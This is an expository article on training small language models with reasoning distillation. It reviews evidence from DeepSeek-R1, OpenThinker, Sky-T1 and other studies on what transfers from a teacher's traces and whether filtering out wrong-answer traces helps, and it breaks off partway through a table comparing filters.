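# Training smaller models on unfiltered reasoning traces: what transfers, and when filtering helps

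## How a small model is trained on a larger model's reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Given a competition problem, it may write thousands of words of attempts, checks and restarts before a short solution. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, and they have found that a smaller model can acquire much of the same ability by training to reproduce such traces. In this procedure, called reasoning distillation, the model that writes the traces is the teacher and the smaller model is the student.

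A teacher's traces contain mistakes as well as good reasoning. Developers can remove the bad traces before training the student or train on all of them. Filtering matters more when the student's errors are copied from the traces, because it can't prevent errors that arise when the student learns good traces imperfectly.

A trace is ordinary text that the model generates token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), just as it generates an answer. The developer's essay *what is reasoning* describes the separate place for the trace as a convention that the model learns in training. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, puts its trace between a pair of tags. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from the training data. The problem is to find the one whole number n for which the minimum of a certain sum of square roots is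 also a whole number. The trace starts with a geometric picture, switches to calculus and reaches the expression √(n⁴ + 289). It continues with "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps", followed by a recheck, a factorisation of 289 and the result n = 12. After the closing tag, a solution repeats the derivation without the detours.

### From a trace to a training example

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, describe the standard training example as a triplet of question, trace and answer. The developer joins the trace and the answer into one response, y, and gives the question, x, as the prompt. The student then goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training in which a model learns to predict each next token of given texts. Yu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Stepwise-Querying*, write out the usual objective, which for a single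 example is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the student's adjustable parameters, y_t for the t-th token of the teacher's response, and y_{<t} for all the response tokens before it. The loss L is small when the student gives each response token a high probability. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over all examples. The loss excludes the question's tokens, which the student receives as input but does not have to predict.

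Take the question "What is 3 + 4 + 5?" and a response of four tokens, "First 7 then 12". The first three tokens are the trace and the last is the answer. Suppose that the student, before training, assigns these probabilities:

| Token to predict | Response so far | Probability p | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 7 | First | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| then | First 7 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
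| 12 | First 7 then | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The product of the four probabilities is 0.09, which is the chance that the student would write exactly this response unaided. The loss is −log 0.09, or 2.41. If training raises the probability of "12" to 0.50, the loss falls to 1.71.

When the teacher mistakenly writes "First 8 then 13", the loss formula stays the same, and it has no term for whether the arithmetic is correct. If the student gives "8" a probability of 0.05, that one token adds 3.00 to the loss, more than the whole correct response did, and the update strongly increases the probability of the error. The token "13" correctly follows from "8", since 8 + 5 is 13, so the faulty response also trains one sound step.

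Real responses are far longer. The mathematics examples in DeepSeek's data average 6,094 tokens, and the final number takes up only a few of them. The student learns from the whole response, but a check on the final answer covers only that number.

### The teacher's text and the student's own

During training, y_{<t} is the teacher's text, even where the student would have written something different, but in use it is the student's own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. In the example above, the student always saw "First 7" before predicting "then". If it writes "First 8" in use, it must continue from text that may not appear in the training data. Its next tokens are then less reliable, and they become part of the context for later tokens.

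Long traces make the problem worse. Suppose each token a student writes has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of departing from anything the teacher would write. The chance that the student writes 6,094 tokens without a departure is 0.999 to the power 6,094, or about 0.2%. The rate is invented and real slips are not independent, but a student that is very accurate on each token can still stray from the kind of text it was trained on in almost every long response.

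Traces include passages in which the teacher expresses doubt about a step and goes back, so the student gets some practice at recovering from errors. But these are the teacher's errors, which may not resemble the student's own. Filtering cannot remove this mismatch between the teacher's text and the student's, because it exists even when every training trace is perfect. On-policy distillation addresses the mismatch directly by having the student write the text and the teacher score each token.

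### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In the best-known use of the method, DeepSeek released six student models alongside R1, and many open projects then tried to reproduce them.

The traces came from an intermediate version of R1, after a first round of reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model, here mainly for correct answers). Guo and colleagues assembled 804,745 examples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, about 20,000 in science and logic, and 177,812 on general matters such as writing and open-ended questions. They report that about 600,000 of these are reasoning examples. They reused much of the rest from the training data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

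DeepSeek trained six existing open models on this set, four from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Llama, with between 1.5 billion (1.5B) and 70 billion parameters. Training made two to three passes over the data, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens. The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it wanted to show what distillation could do, although adding reinforcement learning could have raised the scores substantially. Willison (2025) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who found it the most surprising part of R1 that about 800,000 samples of "good" reasoning were enough to convert other models into reasoning models.

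Reports of such results often use two tests. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for high-school students. Each answer is a whole number, so a program can grade it. There are 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

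A single run is noisy with so few questions, and the decoding method also affects the results. Guo and colleagues avoided greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, because it made long-output models repeat themselves more. This was an early sign of the looping that the R1 students later became known for. They instead sampled at random at a temperature of 0.6 (temperature controls how far sampling strays from the most likely tokens). They drew 64 responses to each AIME and GPQA question and reported the average share that were correct, which they call pass@1.

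Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If c of n sampled responses are correct, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, one correct response in four gives a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@2 of 50%. A majority vote is stricter, since a question counts as solved only if the most frequent answer is correct.

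| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 | GPQA Diamond, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 52.7% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4% | 80.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7% | 80.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 83.3% | 62.1% |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0% | 86.7% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | – | 71.5% |

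The gains vary by benchmark. On AIME, the smallest student scores three times as high as the 9.3% of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model that does not write long traces. On GPQA, the student stays within nine points of guessing, while GPT-4o scores 49.9%. Voting raises the 7B student's AIME score from 55.5% to 83.3%. A vote can correct only mistakes that differ from sample to sample, so many of the student's errors there varied between samples.

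Scores from different teams are hard to compare. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Guha and colleagues measured the same 7B student at 51.3% on AIME 2024, close to DeepSeek's figure, but at 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, 16 points below DeepSeek's. Prompts, sampling settings and how a program extracts the answer can all change a score. A gap of a few points between two training sets is therefore meaningful only when one team measured both in the same way.

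### What "unfiltered" means

DeepSeek trained its student models on filtered traces. For each reasoning prompt, Guo and colleagues sampled several responses and kept only the correct ones. They checked correctness with rules where possible, and for some other prompts they used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the response with a reference answer. They also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, because the raw output was sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read". The R1 students are therefore poor evidence about training on raw traces. They are better evidence about which faults remain after filtering, since any faults they have are unlikely to come from wrong final answers in the reasoning data.

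Developers use several kinds of filter, often together:

- An answer filter keeps a trace only if its final answer matches a known one or, for code, passes unit tests. Guha and colleagues filtered their earlier OpenThoughts-114K dataset this way. Without a known answer, a developer can keep the traces that agree with the majority.
- A repetition filter drops traces in which the same passage recurs more than a set number of times.
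- A length filter drops traces outside a range of token counts. It can come in as a technicality: Yu and colleagues leave out any example that does not fit the student's training window.
- A language filter drops traces that switch between languages, as R1's precursor did between Chinese and English.
- A style filter drops traces for their form, such as overlong paragraphs or unwanted formatting.
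- A judge model reads the response and passes or fails it. It can catch a bad step above a correct answer, though it makes errors of its own.

Traces are unfiltered when a developer applies none of these filters and trains on every sample as the teacher wrote it. Selecting questions is a separate step. Guha and colleagues prefer questions that a language model rates as hard, but the traces for those questions can still be unfiltered. Public datasets also mix filtered and unfiltered traces. OpenThoughts2-1M, from the same group, draws on 600,000 verified samples and 200,000 unverified ones.

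### Who still shows raw traces

A developer may not have the teacher's real trace to apply these filters to. Some closed laboratories showed their models' traces for a time. Guha and colleagues credit the visible traces of Google's Gemini, along with those of the open models QwQ and R1, with opening up this kind of distillation. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but customers had to ask their account team for the full reasoning of the Claude 4 models.

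By late 2026, the large closed laboratories showed summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the raw text. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, explains that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the original. Newer Claude models hide even the summary unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also offers a summary and withholds the raw tokens, according to the GPT-5.5 edition of its *Reasoning models*. Google describes Gemini's "thought summaries" as summaries of the model's raw thoughts. One reason for withholding the raw text is to prevent distillation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company encrypts Claude's reasoning to stop others from training on it without permission. Anthropic tightened the rules further for accounts opened from 31 August 2026.

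These limits apply to any dataset advertised as a frontier model's reasoning. If the seller collected it through the ordinary interface, the "reasoning" is a summary by another model. Anthropic warns that the number of tokens it bills does not match the number a customer sees. A student trained on such text imitates the summariser's prose, which probably omits many of the original's detours and repetitions. Other datasets contain reconstructed reasoning. Yu and colleagues prompt a teacher model for a brief solution, then prompt it again about each step and combine the replies into a long derivation. This may work well as training data, but it is not a record of how the teacher reached its answer.

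Experiments on unfiltered traces need a teacher whose raw output anyone can read. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3 meet that condition, as does gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. A user in the developer-forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* notes that gpt-oss's reasoning text is fully accessible.

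## What makes reasoning ability transfer

Training on unfiltered traces can produce a very large gain. Guha and colleagues used SFT alone to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which normally writes short solutions, on 1.2 million traces from QwQ-32B, without removing those with wrong answers. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, scores 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 8.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Gains on other tests are similar in size. The score on GPQA Diamond rises from 24.6%, about the level of guessing, to 53.7%, and the score on HMMT, a student contest run by Harvard and MIT, rises from 2.0% to 42.7%. Guha and colleagues kept HMMT and AIME 2025 out of their experiments until they had settled the recipe, so they did not tune the data to those tests. But on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the score falls from 12.7% to 10.2%.

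Earlier models in the same project scored 12.7%, 25.3% and 38.7% on AIME 2025, with training sets of 17,000, 114,000 and about a million examples. The team also changed the questions and the teacher between models, so the amount of data can't explain all of the improvement. Still, the best of these students learned from traces that nobody had checked.

### Damaging traces on purpose

In *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, the study behind the Sky-T1 models, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged traces in several ways and measured how much of the gain remained. The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B, and the student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The reference training set had 4,618 traces with correct final answers. Scores are averages over four mathematics tests, including AIME 2024.

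| Change to the training traces | Average score, or effect |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Every trace ends in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62% |
| All reflection phrases ("wait", "let me check") removed | 63% |
| Steps deleted | Falls steadily, down to the untrained student's level |
| Steps replaced with steps from other traces | Falls to the untrained student's level or below |
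| Steps shuffled | Falls sharply; 13.3 points lower on AIME 2024 with 67% of steps shuffled |

Training on intact traces raises the student's average by 10 to 12 points, depending on whether the untrained baseline is the 56.7% the paper gives in this comparison or the 54.2% it gives elsewhere. Training on traces that all end in a wrong answer still produces more than half of that gain, as does training on traces with random digits, which may contain lines such as "1+1=3".

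For the last three rows, another model split each trace into steps, cutting wherever the teacher checked its work, backtracked or changed its approach. Li and colleagues then altered 33%, 67% or 100% of the steps without changing the written solution that followed the trace. With every step deleted, the student still trained on correct and detailed solutions, but its scores stayed near the untrained level. Short solutions from a public dataset did worse still, lowering the AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 13.3%, while QwQ's full traces raised it to 40.0%.

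Students trained on shuffled steps looked as if they were reasoning. When all steps were shuffled, they wrote 18,054 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 13,088 for students trained on intact traces, and used more reflection phrases. But over 92% of their responses opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on traces with foreign steps wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1". In both experiments, the students learned what reasoning steps look like but not when to use them.

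The next-token objective may explain why order matters more than content. If 70% of the digits are replaced with uniformly random ones, the right digit still appears 37% of the time at a given position (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the 70%), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. Random errors are spread across nine wrong digits, so the right digit stays the most likely. A mistake that the teacher makes the same way every time would not be spread out like this.

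Traces with wrong answers still contain many sound steps, both before and after the error. Shuffling damages the link between every step and the next. The student learns that a step need not follow from the previous one, and so learns to ignore the context it most needs. Li and colleagues also attribute the harm from shuffling to lost logical consistency, though they did not test this explanation.

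The small differences in the table may be noise, because Li and colleagues trained only once per condition and a drop of 3.2 points in the average could come from four AIME problems. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether wrong answers do slight harm or none, but the drop after structural damage is too large and consistent to be noise. Li and colleagues also warn that results from a few thousand traces may not hold for much larger training sets.

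### Traces that a program can check

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had learned a great deal of mathematics before it was trained on these traces. It could already add, which is plausibly why it could ignore a wrong digit. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage by training 124-million-parameter models from scratch on iGSM, a synthetic set of grade-school word problems. A program writes both the problems and the traces, so there is no teacher model.

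A typical problem describes how many manatees live in each salt marsh and how many organs each manatee has, then asks for the organs per marsh. The trace computes one quantity per sentence. All arithmetic is modulo 23 (only the remainder after division by 23 is kept), so 21 + 18 gives 16. Difficulty is the number of operations the answer requires, which is up to 15 in training problems and up to 23 in test problems.

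The program also tracks which quantities each step should use, so it can check a student's trace exactly, which isn't possible with ordinary traces in English. A valid trace defines every quantity before using it, uses the right quantities in each step, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the quantity that answers the question.

Puduppully and colleagues damaged the training traces in two ways. In the swapped condition, they paired each problem with a valid trace for an unrelated problem. In the scrambled condition, they shuffled the tokens in the first part of each trace as a single block and left the remaining sentences intact.

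| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
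| No trace, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The models trained on swapped traces answered 82% of familiar-type problems correctly, although every trace they wrote belonged to some other problem. Models trained with no trace reached 87.6% (bottom row), so the swapped traces did not help and perhaps did a little harm. The 82% is therefore weak evidence that the content of a trace hardly matters.

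The 82% also depends on easy problems. The swapped-trace models solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. Beyond the training range, they scored 16% to 17%, compared with about 15% for a model that always answers 0. Small models evidently need useful written working for long problems but not for short ones.

The scrambled traces are better evidence that a trace can help without being readable. With 30% of sentences scrambled, the model solved 74.9% of 15-operation problems, compared with 24.7% with no trace, and none of its traces passed the checker. The scrambled block still contains the names and values that the later sentences need, and those sentences are still in the right order to lead to the answer. That may be why scrambling reduced accuracy so little compared with shuffling the steps in the Sky-T1 experiments, which disrupted the order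 of the whole trace.

The checker also found faults in the models trained only on correct traces. At 15 operations, 0.5% of their correct answers came with an invalid trace. At 23 operations, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376). About half of those invalid traces had no grammar or arithmetic errors and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem. Most of these used a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value, or made an error that a later multiplication by zero cancelled.

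Every training trace was valid, so no filter on the training data could have prevented these faults. If such a model served as a teacher on hard problems, nearly a third of the traces that passed an answer filter would contain faulty reasoning.

In an earlier study of maze-solving, Valmeekam and colleagues found that models trained on swapped traces did well on new types of maze, sometimes better than any other models. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that their own result differs because the new mazes changed the layout within a grid of fixed size, while harder iGSM problems need a longer chain of dependent steps. If so, the content of a trace matters once a problem needs more steps than the model can carry out without writing them down. The iGSM figures are somewhat noisy on the hardest problems, where two runs on correct traces differed by ten points.

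### Which sentences come from the teacher

Damage experiments show what a student needs from its training data, but they don't show where its own later sentences come from. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, developed a way to trace them. They sampled responses from distilled models (students after training) on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. They then fed each response to the distilled model, its teacher and the student as it was before training, and recorded the probability each one gave to every sentence. For a sentence of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the measure is the geometric mean

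$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k\right)$$

which puts short and long sentences on the same scale. Liu and colleagues sorted the sentences into four groups:

- Shared sentences have nearly the same probability under all three models, within 0.1.
- Teacher sentences are clearly more probable under the teacher than under the original student, by a margin set between 0.1 and 0.2 for each model and test.
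- Student sentences are more probable under the original student by the same margin.
- Boosted sentences have similar probabilities under the teacher and the original student, but a different and usually higher one under the distilled model.

If the teacher gives a sentence a probability of 0.80 and the original student gives it 0.35, it counts as a teacher sentence. If the teacher gives it 0.52, the original student 0.50 and the distilled model 0.75, training has raised the probability of a sentence the original student might have written anyway.

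Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were common near the start of a response, where the model analyses the question and plans. In DeepSeek's 7B student, they also became dominant after about 4,000 tokens. That student started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which handles only about 4,000 tokens of text well, so it had few learned patterns of its own for longer responses. This did not happen in an 8B student whose starting model had a longer context.

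As a check, Liu and colleagues took a model that had learned from R1 and replaced R1 with gpt-oss-120b as the teacher in their analysis. Teacher sentences then became the rarest group, which suggests that the method detects the influence of a particular teacher and not just the general style of reasoning models.

In the 7B and 8B students, teacher sentences were more common in correct responses and boosted sentences in incorrect ones, so training apparently brings out some bad habits in small students. In the later parts of responses from LIMO-v2, a 32B student trained on only 800 traces, boosted sentences were instead more common when the answer was right.

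These are correlations, and hard problems may produce both more errors and a different mix of sentences. Liu and colleagues also chose the R1 response with the most teacher sentences for each training question, which raised a 4B student's average from 56.2% to 58.7%. But choosing the longest response gave 57.9%, so the extra text could account for most of the gain.

### Reasoning traces against plain answers

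In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of training on a strong teacher's reasoning from the effect of seeing more of its answers. For every prompt, they collected responses from Qwen3-235B-A22B with its reasoning mode on and with it off. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on either the plain answers or the reasoning traces with answers. They used two sets of prompts, one general (1.3 million examples) and one mathematical (300,000).

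The table gives the advantage of training on traces, in percentage points, over training the same student on plain answers.

| Training prompts | Test questions | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General | General, multiple-choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| General | Maths, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
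| General | Maths, multiple-choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |
| Maths | General, open-ended | −23.6 | −12.5 | −11.2 | −6.1 | −1.6 |
| Maths | General, multiple-choice | −14.9 | −8.1 | −0.5 | +6.6 | +8.7 |
| Maths | Maths, open-ended | −5.3 | +3.2 | +12.0 | +14.0 | +14.9 |
| Maths | Maths, multiple-choice | −8.2 | +2.2 | +7.0 | +8.4 | +7.6 |

Training on reasoning traces from general prompts helped in almost every case. At open-ended mathematics, a 3B student trained on these traces beat a 14B student trained on plain answers. The smallest student gained little in mathematics, and when trained on traces from mathematical prompts, it did worse on every kind of test, including mathematics. The traces, rather than the subject, caused the losses on general questions, since students trained on plain answers to the same mathematical prompts did not show them.

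The gains on general open-ended questions are a little surprising given earlier work on prompting. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed over 100 papers on chain-of-thought prompting, which asks an existing model to reason step by step, and found large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. Training on traces seems to help more broadly than prompting does, at least when the training prompts are also broad.

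Traces also take more compute to train on, because they run 5 to 20 times as long as plain answers. With the same compute, a developer could train a larger model on plain answers, which Boizard and colleagues found was usually the better choice. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B student trained on plain answers matched a 3B student trained on traces while using a fifth of the training compute. On open-ended tasks, students trained on traces became competitive at 7B and above. In law, code and physics, too, the format of the question predicted the value of traces better than the subject did.

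Boizard and colleagues trained student models on plain answers first and used reasoning traces for only the last quarter of the examples. The students kept most of the accuracy gain from traces.

### New skill or existing skill

If a few traces greatly improve a student model's reasoning, they may only be triggering a skill it already had. A related question, which *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as open, is whether training on traces improves reasoning in general or only teaches better heuristics, which may fail on unfamiliar problems. Later experiments partly support both possibilities.

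Li and colleagues lean towards the view that the student mostly draws on skill it already has. They repeated their training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here under 5% of the total. With 7,000 QwQ traces, the LoRA student scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, against 33.3% for the student whose weights were all trained. They suggest that the student learns patterns of reasoning and little new knowledge. A small update is weak evidence on its own, though, because a new procedure may not take many parameters to store.

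Their sampling experiment is more informative. They drew many responses from each untrained student and counted a problem as solved if any response was correct. The untrained students matched their trained versions on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, when given 2 to 16 attempts per problem. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the problems in eight attempts and also gained little from training. Traces helped most where the student could already sometimes reach the answer.

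This comparison relies on someone who knows the right answer to pick out the successful attempt. In use, a student model has to select a good attempt without that help, so going from one success in sixteen tries to success on most tries is a real gain. Training may add the ability to choose among steps the student could already produce. The provenance results fit this view. Liu and colleagues found that the students already produced some checks and changes of direction before training, and that training made them more frequent.

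*What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, a 2026 study of Polish-language models, offers some further support for the view that transfer depends on a model's existing skill. Training on reasoning traces raised an 8B model's science score by 28.6% in relative terms and an 11B model's by 5.0%. The researchers interpret the 8B model's gain as the release of latent knowledge. A low starting score also makes a large relative gain easier, so these figures are not conclusive. Training on a set of especially long traces made the 8B model lose earlier abilities but improved the 11B model's reasoning.

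The existing-skill explanation is harder to reconcile with how 7B students' results changed as the data grew. Two teams trained Qwen students on Bespoke-Stratos-17K, a public set of 17,000 R1 traces. Li and colleagues' 32B student improved from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024. Guha and colleagues report a 7B student that scored 14.3%, no better than the 15.0% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two starting models had almost the same score, but only the larger one improved, presumably because it had abilities that its initial score did not show.

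With 1.2 million traces, however, the 7B OpenThinker3 reached 69.0% on the same test. The questions and the teacher had also changed, but those changes are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points. If 17,000 traces were too few to bring out a hidden skill in the small student, the larger set probably taught it something new. The iGSM models provide clearer evidence that traces can teach a new skill, since they started with none and learned to solve long problems only when their traces contained usable content.

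What makes reasoning ability transfer probably depends on the student model and on how much data it gets. A large student that can already do the mathematics can learn the order of steps in a good attempt from traces full of wrong digits. Wrong content should do more harm to a student that still has to learn the mathematics, because it is less able to correct the errors.

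## Traces with wrong answers and the effect of removing them

The most common filter on reasoning traces removes those with wrong answers. With this filter, the developer pays for traces that are never used to train the student and can use only questions whose answers are known or checkable.

Researchers have tested whether removing wrong-answer traces is worthwhile by training a student only on those traces or by comparing a filtered dataset with an unfiltered one. In most of these tests, wrong answers raise or lower the student's scores by only a few points. Larger effects occur mainly with weak teachers and on tasks where one bad step ruins the result.

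### Training on wrong answers alone

In the Sky-T1 experiments, training only on traces with wrong answers lowered the student's score by about three points. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found no consistent loss. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from a public mathematics collection and split its traces by whether the final answer was correct. They trained Olmo3-7B, an open base model from the Allen Institute for AI, on one group or the other. Every run made 6,400 updates to the student's weights, with one trace per update, so a run could use 6,400 traces once each or fewer traces several times.

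| Training set | Final answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 traces, once each | Wrong | 15.0% | 13.3% | 4.5% |
| 6,400 traces, once each | Correct | 13.3% | 15.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,600 traces, 4 times each | Wrong | 30.2% | 27.5% | 11.9% |
| 1,600 traces, 4 times each | Correct | 27.3% | 26.0% | 10.4% |
| 400 traces, 16 times each | Wrong | 40.0% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| 400 traces, 16 times each | Correct | 37.3% | 34.2% | 23.4% |

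Training on the wrong traces gives the higher score in seven of the nine comparisons. But every gap on AIME is smaller than one problem, so these results show a tie rather than an advantage for wrong answers.

The 5.9-point gap on GPQA is larger but hard to interpret. Most of the GPQA scores in the table are far below chance, which suggests that many responses never reached an answer. In a related experiment on general-purpose traces, Kopiczko and colleagues found that students who saw each trace only once finished just 24% of their responses before the token limit. The students trained on wrong traces may have scored higher simply because they finished more often.

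*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with more student models. The team sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off, so these were ordinary worked solutions rather than long reasoning traces. A program sorted them into 22,222 correct and 25,778 wrong solutions. On five mathematics tests, students trained on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on the correct ones.

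That ratio slightly overstates how well the wrong solutions worked, because it includes problems that the student could solve before training. The wrong solutions produced 94.7% as much improvement as the correct ones. Results outside mathematics were just as close. The table shows the average of three tests covering general knowledge, science and programming.

| Student | Before training | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
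|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17.1% | 23.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.4% | 37.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.7% | 32.2% | 31.3% |

Yu, Liang and colleagues checked whether students trained on wrong answers had memorised them by testing the students on their training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of these problems before training, 36.4% after training on correct solutions, and 34.6% after training on wrong ones, even though in the last case it had seen only wrong answers to those problems.

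One likely reason is that a teacher sampled 16 times makes different mistakes, so training doesn't strongly reinforce any single wrong answer. The same was true of the random digits in the Sky-T1 experiments. A teacher that repeats the same mistake would be a harder test.

Wrong solutions can also supplement a small set of correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% on the mathematics tests when trained on 512 correct solutions, and 26.4% when five wrong solutions were added for each correct one. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. The larger set also gave the student six times as many training examples per pass, and it was not compared with a set enlarged with correct solutions. The result therefore shows that adding wrong solutions is better than adding no data, which is often the only alternative when a teacher fails on most of the available problems.

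### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Sorting traces by whether their answers are correct also sorts them by problem difficulty. Suppose a teacher attempts an easy problem and a hard one 16 times each, and solves the easy one 15 times and the hard one once. The correct traces then include 15 for the easy problem and one for the hard problem, and the incorrect traces include the reverse. A student trained on the incorrect traces gets worse answers but harder problems, and the two effects may cancel out.

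Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, came closer to holding the problem fixed. They sampled 64 solutions per problem from Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google model that writes ordinary step-by-step solutions. Where possible, they picked one correct and one wrong solution to each problem. They compared these with the human-written solutions that come with most of the benchmarks.

The four benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MBPP (short Python programs) and Countdown. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once.

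| Benchmark | Student | Human solutions | Wrong model solutions | Correct model solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |
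| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16% | 36% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21% | 38% |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18% | 34% |

Chandra and colleagues emphasise that training on a model's wrong solutions works better than training on people's correct ones. The last two columns matter more to a developer deciding whether to filter, and there the correct solutions give better results on every benchmark except GSM8K.

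GSM8K is also the dataset where the wrong and correct solutions were not matched by problem. Its problems were easy for the teacher, so only 594 wrong solutions were available, and the 594 correct ones were drawn at random from 6,913. The wrong solutions therefore came from problems the teacher sometimes failed, while the correct ones came from typical problems. Training on wrong solutions apparently comes closest to matching training on correct ones when the wrong solutions also come from harder problems.

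The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The lead on GSM8K is only one or two points on 1,319 questions. Each figure is also the best test score reached at any point in training, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate.

On Countdown, students trained on correct solutions score 16 to 20 points higher than students trained on wrong ones. Before training, none of the students could do the task without worked examples, so they had to learn it from the solutions. A single wrong operation is also enough to miss the target. The students still learned something from wrong solutions, perhaps the rules of the game, because the researchers kept only wrong solutions that followed those rules.

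### Filtered and unfiltered datasets

Developers choose between a whole dataset and a filtered version of it, and the two usually differ in only a minority of traces. Few developers would train on wrong traces alone.

Guha and colleagues compared several filters while developing the recipe for OpenThinker3. For mathematics, they generated 63,200 responses with DeepSeek-R1, applied a filter and sampled 31,600 of the responses that passed. As a control, they drew 31,600 responses at random. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each of these sets and on all 63,200 responses, and averaged its scores over eight tests.

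| Filter on mathematics responses | Average | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 63,200) | 41.9% | 65.6% | 15.2% | 46.4% |
| Random half | 41.6% | 64.8% | 14.9% | 46.7% |
| Keep the shortest | 41.1% | 63.7% | 14.8% | 46.7% |
| Remove non-English text | 41.1% | 63.1% | 14.2% | 48.6% |
| Remove responses that a GPT model judged wrong | 40.0% | 61.4% | 13.1% | 48.3% |
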